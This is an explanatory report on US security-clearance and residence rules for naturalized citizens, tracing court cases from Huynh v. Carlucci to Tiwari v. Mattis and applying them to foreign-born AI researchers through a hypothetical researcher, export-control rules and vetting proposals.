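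The Defense Department tried a waiting period for naturalized citizens in 1987, and a federal judge blocked the rule for two of the people it affected. Judges have also rejected two other policies that treated naturalized citizens worse than other Americans. Some agencies instead require everyone, including people born in the United States, to have lived in the country for several recent years. That rule is easier to defend, but it excludes many people whose years abroad investigators could have checked.

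### The 1987 rule

The Defense Department's rule took effect on January 2, 1987. It applied to naturalized citizens who came from any of 29 countries or areas with interests "adverse to the United States", or who had lived in one for a significant part of their lives. They could not get a clearance until they had been citizens for five years or had lived in the United States for the past ten. China was not on the list, but the department later admitted that it had secretly applied the rule to people from China.

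The only way around the rule was a limited access authorization, which required a "compelling need" and a polygraph. It never covered Top Secret material or anything the government would not release to the person's country of origin.

Phong and Vien Huynh, a brother and sister from South Vietnam, challenged the rule in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Huynh v. Carlucci* (1988). They had escaped in 1978, reached the United States in 1979 and become citizens in 1985. Both worked at a Navy weapons research center in Dahlgren, Virginia, he as an electrical engineer and she as a computer scientist.

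The rule required either ten years of residence, which the Huynhs would have completed in 1989, or five years of citizenship, which they would have completed in 1990, so they had to wait until 1989. Vien started work in July 1987, so her wait would have been about two years. But a supervisor told them about the rule on her first day, and officials advised both to look for other jobs. Within two months the Navy had moved Vien to the maintenance and construction department, because 90 percent of the computer jobs in her old branch needed a clearance. Phong already had an interim Secret clearance, but his promotion stalled and a supervisor kept suggesting that he try the private sector.

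After the Huynhs sued, the Defense Department decided that Phong was eligible after all because he had applied before the rule took effect, although the Navy's memos said that only people with a final clearance were exempt. It also decided that keeping Vien was "critical", although she had just graduated and had no experience in her field. It reasoned that the Navy would otherwise have to recruit someone else, which is true of almost any employee. The Huynhs did not know where they stood, even though that certainty is one of the main attractions of a fixed rule.

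### One spy in 22 years

The Defense Department defended the rule by saying that investigators usually could not get background information from the listed countries, and that what they did get was harder to verify than information from elsewhere. Supporters of individual refusals use the same argument.

Judge Thomas Hogan did not dispute that this information was hard to get, but he asked whether the problem justified refusing everyone in the group. For decades before 1987, the government had reviewed new citizens one by one, and the department conceded in its own report that few known cases of hostile agents getting in had resulted from its policies. Its counterintelligence chief, who said he knew of every espionage case against the United States and its allies since 1966, could name only one spy in those 22 years whom the rule would have kept from getting a clearance. In the previous three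 years alone, there had been at least 23 incidents of spying by citizens the rule did not cover.

By these figures, the rule would have prevented very little known espionage, but that does not mean the people it covered were less likely to spy. Incidents involving people the rule did not cover averaged almost eight a year, compared with one spy in 22 years among those it did. The rates per person would be equal if the people covered made up about 1 in 170 of everyone compared. They may well have been a smaller share, since the rule covered only recent citizens from 30 countries. The three years were also unusually bad for espionage, which makes the contrast look larger.

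The rule might not even have stopped the one spy, because a patient agent could wait until the period ended.

Hogan applied "strict scrutiny", the hardest test for the government to pass in American constitutional law, which courts use when the government classifies citizens by national origin. The government must show that treating a group differently is necessary to serve a compelling interest and that the policy is precisely tailored to that interest. The department argued for an easier test because the rule was temporary and covered only some naturalized citizens. Hogan rejected this argument and added that he had trouble finding even a rational basis for the rule. The only justification he could see was convenience, and the department had not shown that it needed the savings.

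### What the ruling left open

On February 11, 1988, Hogan issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the department from applying the rule to the two Huynhs while their case continued. He had not yet decided whether they could sue on behalf of everyone the rule affected.

He also left officials free to consider, in an individual review, an applicant's "lack of verifiable background information," the risk of coercion, and the hostility of the country the applicant came from. The department could therefore have refused Vien Huynh if nobody could confirm her childhood in Vietnam, but it had to review her file first.

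The rule is no longer in force, although the injunction alone did not repeal it. SEAD 4 sets no waiting period for naturalized citizens. By 2018, the Defense Department was telling a court that naturalized citizens in general did not face the extra checks it had imposed on one group of immigrant soldiers.

### Ten years before becoming a diplomat

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had rejected a waiting period for new citizens before Hogan's ruling. In *Faruki v. Rogers* (1972), it rejected a law that required Foreign Service officers, the country's career diplomats, to have been citizens for at least ten years.

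John Faruki was born in India in 1935, became a citizen of Pakistan, and moved to the United States in 1959. The State Department hired him in 1964 to teach at the institute that trains its diplomats, and he naturalized in 1966. But when he applied to take the Foreign Service entrance exam in 1971, the department told him he had not been a citizen long enough. He could not have joined until he was 41, in a career where seniority mattered.

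The government said that diplomats needed to know American life well. Two of the three judges agreed with that aim but found that the ten-year rule served it badly:

- It kept out people who knew the country well. A child who arrived as a baby but became a citizen at 15 would have had to wait until 25.
- It let in people who might know the country poorly. Someone born abroad to American parents could take the exam without ever having set foot in the United States.
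- The department already had a better test, since its written and oral exams covered American history, government and culture.

Judge George Hart dissented. He thought Congress could reasonably expect people raised by American parents to absorb American customs at home. He wrote that even if a residence rule would have worked better, judges should not replace Congress's choice with their own.

*Faruki* is only partly relevant to clearances, because the government did not defend the law as a protection against disloyalty. Also, although an exam can measure what someone knows about American history, it cannot show whether a foreign intelligence service once recruited them. The majority's second objection applies more directly to clearances. If the problem is missing information, a rule about citizenship does not cover a native-born American who has just spent five years in Oxford.

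### The soldiers who had to wait

The Defense Department created another waiting period in September 2016 for soldiers who had enlisted through MAVNI, the Army's program for immigrants with language or medical skills. Although these soldiers had already passed the Army's special screening, those who had become citizens could not get a clearance until they finished their first enlistment.

Seventeen of them sued in February 2017. The department dropped the rule that June, while the judge was considering whether to block it, but it had already affected several careers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, Lieutenant Kirti Tiwari became an officer about eight months late. Sergeant Valdeta Mehanja, a former flight instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the air, wanted to fly Black Hawk helicopters, but by the time she could get a clearance, she was too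 old to apply for the training. Sergeant Sandeep Singh passed the Special Forces selection course but could not get a clearance in time for the next stage, and later decided not to re-enlist.

A waiting period can do more harm than its length suggests. Nine months is a short delay for a 25-year-old engineer, but it can end the career of someone who is close to an age limit or whose job has to start on a certain date.

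By the time the case, *Tiwari v. Mattis*, went to trial in November 2018, the main dispute was about the database search that the department repeated every two years, even for soldiers who had become citizens. The requirement would still have applied in civilian work, so a former MAVNI soldier who drove a truck for Boeing would have needed the checks even without access to classified information.

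The department argued that it was treating the soldiers differently because of how they had enlisted, not where they came from. Judge Thomas Zilly rejected this argument because only people born outside the United States could enlist that way. Citing *Huynh*, he also rejected the argument that a policy affecting only some naturalized citizens is not discriminatory. An internal memo from May 2017 also hurt the department's case, because it had warned the Secretary of Defense of "significant legal constraints" on screening these citizens more heavily without an individual reason.

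Zilly then applied strict scrutiny and found that the policy failed. The department could not show that the repeat searches would add anything, and it did not require them for American citizens who had never lived in the United States before enlisting, or for soldiers who were still citizens of Micronesia or Palau.

### Ji Chaoqun and the classified reviews

The government's best public example of a threat was Ji Chaoqun, the Chinese recruit whom the FBI had investigated. Zilly accepted that the charges supported "some alarm", but he noted that Ji had been detected even without the stricter policy of 2016.

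Ji's case offers little support to either side, because he had never become a citizen and the dispute was about repeat checks on citizens who had passed the first round.

The government also relied on three classified reviews of the program. Its witnesses described them in general terms, mentioning soldiers' unexplained wealth, hidden foreign travel and unusual questions about equipment. One witness said the reviews had found that the existing checks might not be enough, or that officials might not have used them consistently.

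Zilly could have asked to read the reviews in private but decided not to. He was reluctant to rely on evidence that the soldiers' lawyers could not see or answer, and he thought the documents would probably give an incomplete picture. He also reasoned that he did not need them, because even if the threat was real and protecting against it was a compelling interest, the government still had to show that this policy was necessary.

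This approach was fair to the soldiers, but its weakness is that the need for a check depends partly on the threat. If the reviews had described soldiers whom a foreign government recruited after they passed the first screening, a repeat search would have been much easier to justify. However, the government could have offered an unclassified summary with usable numbers.

### A narrow remedy and no appeal

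On January 31, 2019, Zilly barred the department from requiring the repeat searches, without individual suspicion, for any citizen who had enlisted through the program between February 2012 and September 2016. Two weeks later he rewrote the order to name only the 17 soldiers. He said in a footnote that he was satisfied the new order would also benefit others in the same position.

The government decided not to appeal. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) said it "strongly disagrees" with the decision but gave several reasons for not appealing. The ruling struck down only one part of the monitoring policy, the Army had stopped enlisting people through the program, and the department could still write a new policy. By not appealing, the government also avoided the risk that a higher court would agree with Zilly and bind judges in other cases.

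*Huynh*, *Faruki* and *Tiwari* are good evidence of how judges have reacted to these policies, but all three came from federal trial courts, whose decisions other judges don't have to follow.

### Why individual refusals are harder to challenge

Less than two weeks after Hogan's ruling, the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which has protected clearance decisions from review by judges ever since. Thomas Egan worked at a Navy submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his drinking problems and his criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed. It then fired him because his job required a clearance. The Court reasoned that predicting whether someone will protect secrets is a judgment for the executive branch, and that the board reviewing his dismissal lacked the expertise to review that judgment.

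*Egan* was about a statute, so it left open what happens when a refusal violates the Constitution. Four months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court allowed constitutional claims by a CIA employee who was fired after saying he was gay. Lower courts have struggled to reconcile the two decisions. *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* (Goldberg 2022) found that these courts generally allow challenges to an agency's official policies or procedures but almost never to the merits of an individual decision.

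The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, hears many of these cases and has since become stricter about which claims it will consider. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), an FBI employee of Chinese ancestry had lost his clearance after failing three polygraphs. He said the real reasons were his race, his national origin and his contacts with the press. The court held that *Egan* prevented it from considering even his constitutional claims, at least where Congress has not restricted the president's power over clearances. Congress could therefore change the result, but according to the legal blog Notice & Comment, it would have to say so clearly.

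It is uncertain whether the Huynhs would win today. They could argue that they were challenging a published policy, and that a judge can decide whether a policy discriminates without deciding whether any particular engineer is trustworthy. In *Greenberg* (1993), the D.C. Circuit allowed some constitutional challenges to the methods an agency uses to gather information for clearances. The government could reply that choosing who may see secrets is part of the same presidential power whether officials make the decision for individuals or for whole groups.

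The government has already made a similar argument about a different kind of group. In 2025, President Trump ordered the suspension of clearances at several law firms. According to *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, an article from the advocacy group The Steady State, the government acknowledged that the suspensions covered all of a firm's employees, regardless of their role or military service, but cited *Lee* to argue that courts could not review them.

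Judges can still intervene in some cases. In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) relied on *Greenberg* in ruling for Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers. A presidential order had revoked his clearance without an individual review. The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case in 2026, as Law & Crime reported.

Agencies therefore have an odd incentive to refuse applicants one by one rather than under a general rule. An agency that announces that nobody from Iran may have a clearance for five years risks a lawsuit that it could lose. If it reviews every Iranian-born applicant separately and refuses each one because nobody can verify the applicant's past, the outcome is the same, but a court will probably not review it. Individual review protects applicants only if the reviewers are willing to grant clearances.

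### The jobs at Shannon Airport

Courts can do little about an individual refusal, as four men with both Irish and American citizenship discovered. In 1988, the US immigration service advertised in Irish newspapers for inspectors to work at Shannon Airport, and it tentatively selected the four, who lived in Ireland. The Justice Department's security office then refused to let them start work. It said nobody could investigate them adequately because they had lived in Ireland for years, and it recommended against attempting an investigation. The immigration service withdrew its offers in August 1989.

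An administrative judge found that this was discrimination based on national origin, but the Justice Department overruled him. The men sued, and the D.C. Circuit refused to hear the claim in *Ryan v. Reno* (1999). They had argued that the State Department might have been able to investigate them in Ireland. To decide whether the official reason was a pretext, a judge would have had to ask whether it was a good reason, and *Egan* did not allow that.

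The men had a reasonable complaint on the facts. Ireland was a friendly country with a US embassy, and its police answer American requests when the applicant signs a release. The service had also advertised for people in Ireland and then rejected them because they lived there.

Later in 1989, the Justice Department turned its objection into a rule. Applicants for these jobs had to have spent three of the previous five years living in the United States, working for the US government or military abroad, or living abroad as the dependent of someone doing such work. The rule did not refer to birthplace. It would have excluded the four men at Shannon, but the Huynhs would have met it on the day they became citizens.

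### Residence rules in other agencies and countries

Other American agencies have used the same test. U.S. Customs and Border Protection, for example, has asked in job announcements for three years of US residence in the last five. Under these announcements, some applicants who fell short could make up for it by providing information that investigators can check in the United States, such as the American addresses of people who worked or studied with them abroad.

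Britain generally expects about three years of residence for its basic counterterrorism check, five for the level that allows regular access to secret material and ten for the highest level. Departments may still accept someone who falls short because they were abroad for study, with parents or on government service, particularly if references can cover the time away. They may also consider which country the person was in.

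Australia's rule depends more directly on whether officials can do the checks. Applicants must normally be citizens and have a "checkable background", which means vetting officers can confirm enough of their lives over a set period. The period is five years for the lowest clearance and ten for the levels that cover secret and top secret material. Someone who spent three of those years in Toronto could qualify if Canadian records and references were good enough. If the background is uncheckable, the hiring agency can seek a waiver, but it has to show an exceptional need and assess the risk.

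The Australian test resembles the American rule on significant gaps but is stricter. It covers more years of the applicant's past, and an American agency can record a deviation without showing a special need for the applicant.

### Who would have to wait

The table compares these rules by giving the earliest date on which each of the three hypothetical researchers who applied on December 1, 2026, could qualify. For the first rule, it assumes that both naturalized researchers come from listed countries. The last row shows the current SEAD 4 test and assumes that nobody can confirm what the applicant did abroad.

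| Rule | Chicago native back from Oxford | Doctoral student from Poland | Fast-track citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years of citizenship or ten of residence, for listed countries | Now | Now | October 2031 |
| Ten years of citizenship | Now | September 2036 | October 2036 |
| Three of the last five years in the US | October 2029 | Now | August 2028 |
| All of the last five years in the US | October 2031 | Now | August 2030 |
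| No significant gap under SEAD 4 | April 2031 | Now | February 2030 |

The first two rules are poorly suited to the problem they are supposed to solve. They let the Chicago native apply immediately, although she has spent almost all of the last five years abroad. The ten-year citizenship rule makes the doctoral student wait until 2036, by which time he will have lived in the United States for 22 years. The residence rules are more favorable to him because they count his years as a student.

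A residence rule is also fairer because it asks the same thing of the Chicago native and the fast-track citizen. Both can meet it by staying in the country, whereas nobody can change where they were born. The rule also fits Carney's finding that recent years matter most. A ten-year requirement would keep people waiting much longer for a fairly small gain.

A residence rule excludes people for having lived abroad, even when investigators could verify what they did there. It treats a year in Toronto, where the police and a former employer may both answer questions, the same as a year in Tehran. It also keeps out graduates of foreign universities, people who worked for international companies and those who went abroad to look after a parent, even if a dozen Americans can describe what they were doing. Exceptions for government employees and their families are sensible because officials already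 have records on them, but these exceptions favor people who already had ties to the government.

Living in the United States also does not settle questions about foreign influence. The fast-track citizen could meet the three-year rule in August 2028 and still have a brother in a foreign ministry. An agency would still have to review his case individually, so the rule would only delay that review.

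A residence rule makes the most sense for jobs that attract many similar applicants, when the agency can easily hire someone else and a quick answer matters more than a perfect one. It makes much less sense when only a few people can do the work. In those cases, asking whether anyone can check the applicant's background, as Australia does, is better than asking how long the applicant has been in the country. But investigators then have to look for records and witnesses in each case, which is the work that a rule for the whole group was supposed to avoid.

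## What this means for recently naturalized AI researchers

Many foreign-born AI researchers came to the United States as students and lived there for a decade or more before becoming citizens. When they apply for a clearance, investigators can check most of the required years without leaving the country. For them, close relatives abroad are likely to be a bigger obstacle than missing records. If someone instead arrives from a foreign laboratory and becomes a citizen a year later, investigators have to check most of the required years abroad.

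### Who the researchers are

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, July 2026) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) reports that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers have undergraduate degrees from other countries.

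Estimates of how many come from China vary more. Kraus puts India and China together at about a third of elite researchers. Khawam and Schnabel cite a count in which 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences had gone to college in China. These figures are probably based on different definitions of the group.

Where people studied is also only a rough guide to who might have trouble with an investigation. An American who studied at Oxford would count as foreign-educated, while someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston might not.

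Older figures on doctoral students are more useful for estimating when researchers could become citizens. According to the Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), foreign nationals earned more than half of American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2015 through 2017. In computer science, 87 percent of the international students who finished in 2017 intended to stay. Someone who started a doctorate in 2012, finished in 2017 and got a green card in 2020 could have become a citizen in 2025, after 13 years in the country.

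Indian and Chinese researchers often take longer to naturalize because annual per-country limits can delay their green cards for years. The delay helps with a clearance, however, because it gives investigators more years in the United States to check.

There don't seem to be any public figures on how many AI researchers are naturalized, how long they had lived in the United States before naturalizing, or how many need clearances. AI companies don't publish the nationalities of their staff. The problem could therefore affect anywhere from a few dozen people to several thousand.

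### Which jobs need a clearance

An AI researcher needs a clearance only to see classified information. Building a new model doesn't normally require one, even if the model is worth billions of dollars, because the secrets belong to the company. The researcher would need a clearance to work on a classified military network, test a model against classified weapons data, or read classified reports about hackers targeting the company.

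Export rules restrict some other jobs. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict access to military technology in a similar way.

AI makes these rules harder to follow because a model can generate controlled information that nobody had written down before, so there was no document to lock away. Khawam and Schnabel warn in Just Security that an employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help build a chemical weapon might receive such information from the model.

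Both sets of regulations exclude US citizens, green-card holders, and some refugees and people with asylum from the definition of a foreign person. The table shows how much depends on a person's status.

| Type of work | Citizens, including naturalized ones | Green-card holders | Other foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified work | May apply for a clearance | No clearance, and limited access only in rare cases | No clearance, and limited access only in rare cases |
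| Work with export-controlled technology | No license needed | No license needed | May need a license |
| Other confidential work, such as training a model | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides |

Citizenship therefore matters a great deal for classified work, but it changes nothing under the export rules for someone who already has a green card.

Companies have a lot of discretion under the last row, though employment law limits it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, except when the government requires a clearance for the job and the applicant doesn't have one. A company can ask everyone with access to its most valuable models about their foreign contacts, but asking only employees born in China would be a serious legal risk.

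### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the export rules briefly kept some AI researchers from using their own company's models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including at Anthropic's offices in the United States.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and blocked its foreign-person employees from using them. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation. That decision covered only those two models, so the department could impose the same restriction on another company's model.

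Under the usual definition, a naturalized citizen on Anthropic's staff was not a foreign person and could legally have kept working, while a colleague on a work visa could not, even if both came from the same country and had joined the company at the same time.

The restriction treated a researcher from Canada, where police and former employers may well answer questions, the same as one from Iran. It also did not address a citizen or green-card holder whom a foreign government had recruited. Khawam and Schnabel write in Just Security that, according to The Information, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models altogether. Companies objected, and an executive order that month did not include the idea.

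### A composite case

Lin is a hypothetical researcher whose history combines several situations from earlier sections. She was born in Hangzhou in 1992, finished college there in 2014 and worked for a year at a start-up in Beijing. In August 2015 she moved to Pittsburgh for a doctorate. She returned to Beijing for the summer of 2017 to intern at an American company's research lab.

After finishing her doctorate in 2020, she joined an AI company in San Francisco. She received a green card in May 2021 and became a citizen in August 2026. Her parents still live in Hangzhou. Her mother teaches at a public university there, and her father is retired from a state-owned power company. On December 1, 2026, she applies for a Top Secret clearance so she can test her company's models with an intelligence agency.

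| Check | What investigators can probably confirm | What they probably can't |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | That she has used the same name and fingerprints since 2015 | That the Chinese documents behind her first visa were accurate |
| Police records, 10 years | Her record in Pittsburgh and San Francisco | Whether she had trouble with the police in Beijing in 2017 |
| Employers, 7 years | Her work at the university and the AI company | Nothing important |
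| Latest degree | Her American doctorate | Nothing important |
| References, 7 years | Her character, from classmates and colleagues | Nothing important |
| Neighbors, 3 years | Her life in San Francisco | Nothing important |
| Credit, 7 years | Her American debts | Any Chinese bank account she doesn't mention |
| Close relatives | Her parents' names and the jobs they once listed on visa forms | Whether anyone has put pressure on them |

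Lin's summer internship in Beijing was her only long stay abroad in any of the periods that investigators must check. Those three months are too short and too long ago to count as a significant gap. The company that ran the lab is American, so its head office can confirm the internship, and her old supervisor may have moved back to Seattle. Asking the Beijing police would add little and could reveal to the Chinese government that Lin is applying for a clearance.

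**Her earlier life in China** Investigators don't have to check her college or the start-up unless a problem leads them there. For example, a search of her publications might show that she wrote a 2015 paper with someone who now works at a Chinese military university. The investigator should ask her how well she knew him, then look for another co-author who has since moved to the United States.

Lin's identity is the one old fact that deserves extra effort, as the Army translator's case showed. An investigator could look for a former classmate in California who could confirm from a photograph that Lin is the student they knew. Two such witnesses, at least one of whom Lin did not suggest, would be better evidence than another notary's certificate.

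Many of the colleagues who could serve as Lin's references may also be foreign nationals, but they live in San Francisco, where an investigator can meet them in person. Some may worry about breaking their confidentiality agreements, but the investigator only needs to know whether Lin follows security rules and tells the truth, not what she is building.

China recruits scientists abroad through government programs such as Qiming, as Khawam and Schnabel note in Just Security, and someone with Lin's record could easily have received an invitation. Ignoring it would not harm her. If she took money from such a program and left it off her form, she could lose the clearance over the omission. An investigator should ask her about this directly in her interview, even though a dishonest answer would be hard to disprove.

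None of the American checks should take unusually long. Delay is more likely when a database search for her name matches dozens of other people, or when the adjudicator considers her parents. A faster reply from Hangzhou would not speed up the investigation if nobody needs to write to anyone there.

### The part of the case that more records can't solve

Lin probably doesn't need a deviation, because investigators can cover all of the last five years. She could still lose the clearance over foreign influence.

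China's government is authoritarian, spies on the United States, and pays Lin's mother's salary and her father's pension. An adjudicator would reasonably ask what Lin would do if an official threatened to take these away. The Spanish-born professor could address some of the concerns in his case by resigning from boards, but Lin has no similar way to end her ties to her parents.

If Lin's mother applied for an American visa to visit Pittsburgh in 2018, the application should name her employer, and a record that old would support Lin's account of what her mother does. Lin's 11 years in the United States, her career and any family of her own there would also count in her favor.

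But none of this proves how Lin would respond to a threat. Two adjudicators who knew everything about her past could still disagree about whether to grant her a clearance. Agencies that want to approve more applicants like her would gain more from clear guidance on how to weigh family ties to parents in China than from better access to Chinese records.

### What faster citizenship would change

In April 2026, an OpenAI national security official urged faster citizenship for key AI staff. How faster citizenship affects their clearance investigations depends on whether they have already lived in the United States for years.

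The table compares three versions of Lin. The first is the composite above. The second has the same life but becomes a citizen in August 2022, a little over a year after getting her green card, and applies that December. The third earns her doctorate in Beijing and works at an AI lab there before arriving in the United States with a green card in August 2025. She becomes a citizen in October 2026. The figures ignore short visits.

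| | Ordinary route | Fast track after years in the US | Fast track soon after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies for a clearance | December 2026 | December 2022 | December 2026 |
| Months abroad in the last 5 years | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Months abroad in the last 7 years | 0 of 84 | 3 of 84 | 68 of 84 |
| Months abroad in the last 10 years | 3 of 120 | 35 of 120 | 104 of 120 |

Faster citizenship would have made the second Lin only slightly harder to investigate. Investigators would have lost access to the police records for part of her time in China, but could still have checked her recent jobs, homes and acquaintances. The government could have used her skills four years earlier.

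The third Lin has a potential gap of almost four years, like the fast-track citizen in the earlier example. Her old lab in Beijing probably won't answer American investigators. Unless they can find former colleagues of hers who have emigrated, the agency would need a deviation to clear her before about February 2030.

The current fast track for national security work admits only five people a year, so a larger program would need a new law. Congress could reduce the problem by giving priority to people who have lived in the United States for at least five years on student or work visas.

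Some people who want to recruit foreign talent would not like that. The Institute for Progress has proposed that the Defense Department identify top researchers at Chinese AI labs and hire them away, as the United States did with German rocket scientists after the Second World War. Such a researcher would be much like the third Lin. It might still be worth bringing these researchers to the United States, but they could start on unclassified work while building an American record, since citizenship alone would not give investigators anything new to check.

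### Keeping out Chinese nationals

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republican senators asked the Energy Department in January 2026 to bar Chinese nationals from its national laboratories. They were worried about the Genesis Mission, the department's large AI program.

Their letter said that as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals had received approval for access in recent years, not counting green-card holders. It argued that vetting them would overwhelm the department's counterintelligence staff and could not reveal ties to the Chinese Communist Party, which has 98 million members. It also said Beijing could force even scientists without such ties to hand over what they had learned.

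The request covers noncitizens at government laboratories, not AI companies or naturalized Americans. Neither country would consider Lin a Chinese national, because China's Nationality Law ends a person's citizenship when they settle abroad and voluntarily become a citizen elsewhere. But the senators' reasons could also apply to her, because if nobody can check a person's Party membership in 2025, it will be no easier to check after that person becomes a US citizen in 2026.

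The senators are largely right that ordinary vetting can't rule out Party membership. The Party won't confirm who belongs to it, and a former classmate may not know. Naturalized citizens have at least had to answer a question about membership in a Communist party on their citizenship application. Section 313 of the Immigration and Nationality Act bars naturalization for most people who belonged to one in the previous ten years. Exceptions include people who joined against their will or had to join to get a job. A false answer is hard to detect, but someone who gives one can later lose their citizenship.

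It is less clear how much an adjudicator would learn from Party membership. About 7 percent of China's population belongs to the Party, and many join to help their careers. By Nowrasteh's figures, someone born in China has about a 1 in 614,000 chance of being identified as a spy in a given year. If every one of those spies were a Party member, and members were as common among emigrants as in China, a member's chance would be about 1 in 43,000 per year. The real risk among AI researchers could be much higher, but most Party members would still be harmless.

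The argument about coercion is stronger because it doesn't depend on what someone believes. A loyal researcher with parents in Hangzhou could still give in to a threat against them. But this is a reason to look at the person's family and finances. The risk is much smaller for someone who left China at age four with both parents.

Excluding these researchers also harms security in some ways. Kraus argues that talented people will do their research somewhere, so the United States is better off if they do it in America. Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction might steal secrets for China, but thinks China can gain only a limited amount by copying because it is already close behind. The point about copying is weaker for classified work, because a foreign government that learns how the United States uses AI to find submarines gains something it could not get by building a better model.

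### Vetting people according to their access

Khawam and Schnabel would instead match the depth of vetting to the harm an employee could do. In Just Security, they suggest roughly three levels:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people.
- Employees who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts.
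- The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or turn off its safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire, SEAD 4's guidelines and continuous vetting.

The questions for the middle level come from ITAR, which in some cases lets companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there. Lin's weekly phone calls to her parents would count. Almost every immigrant talks to someone back home, so a sensible reviewer would ask more questions before drawing any conclusion.

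The law limits this approach. Companies can share certain controlled technology with nationals of some partner countries without a license, but no similar exception covers Chinese nationals. Each license application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. The State Department's policy is to deny licenses to share military technology with Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel would keep these employees out of a few weapons-related tests and let them do other work.

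For naturalized citizens, this kind of vetting has a clear advantage over a nationality rule because it is based on their current lives. It also covers native-born employees. A nationality rule would miss a native-born engineer with gambling debts and access to model weights, even though he is an obvious target for recruitment.

A company's own review is weaker because the company can't see most of the evidence. Lin's employer can call her references, but it can't search CIA records or read her immigration file. It is even less likely than a federal investigator to get an answer from Hangzhou. A strict company review could therefore have the same problems as a clearance investigation, with fewer ways to solve them.

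### Government help for companies

President Trump offered companies some of that help on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11). It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days, or by October 3. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the help can include personnel vetting, threat intelligence and joint tests of companies' defenses.

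Passing this kind of vetting does not give an employee a clearance, but the work could overlap with a clearance investigation. If a government office has already confirmed Lin's identity and found no worrying contacts, a clearance investigator should not have to start again.

Government help might also get around a problem with state law. Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California. When an employer there hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character, state law requires the employer to disclose the investigation, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive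 details and send the company only a recommendation about access.

This would protect intelligence sources, but could be very unfair to the employee. A contractor's employee facing a clearance denial gets a statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing. Under the suggested arrangement, Lin might lose her access because she was confused with someone else in a database, and neither she nor her manager would know. Any such program should at least let people correct mistakes about their identity, answer questions about a supposed contact and ask a second official to review the result.

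The government's role in securing AI companies is still in dispute. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision.

### The arrest at OpenAI

A criminal case in San Francisco has made the issue more urgent. On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. He is charged with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations and has pleaded not guilty, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Wall Street Journal's coverage.

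The complaint alleges that a Saudi national hid a recorder behind a television in a conference room used by executives, which he had no permission to enter. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI found the device on about September 30, about two days after it was installed.

Prosecutors also say that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who kept trying to recruit him for an AI venture, and that he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until he owned his stock outright. In a court filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both.

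Prosecutors also say he was days away from fleeing to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. His lawyers say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, so the family could spend his paternity leave there.

A judge first kept him in jail as a flight risk, then agreed on November 24 to release him on a $1 million bond. By then prosecutors had reported finding dozens of recordings from OpenAI on his computer. The defense said prosecutors had also admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent, according to Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), which quotes CNBC. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

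The engineer was close to becoming a naturalized citizen. His lawyers said he had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, held a green card since 2020 and had a citizenship interview in November (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). Because he had a green card, he was not a foreign person under the export rules, so a ban on foreign persons would not have kept him away from OpenAI's models.

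Checking his years abroad, including speaking to his school in Saudi Arabia, would probably have shown very little about the crime prosecutors say he committed in September 2026. He arrived in the United States in about 2011, when he was about 20. Even the ten-year police check for a Top Secret clearance would have gone back only to 2016, about five years after he arrived.

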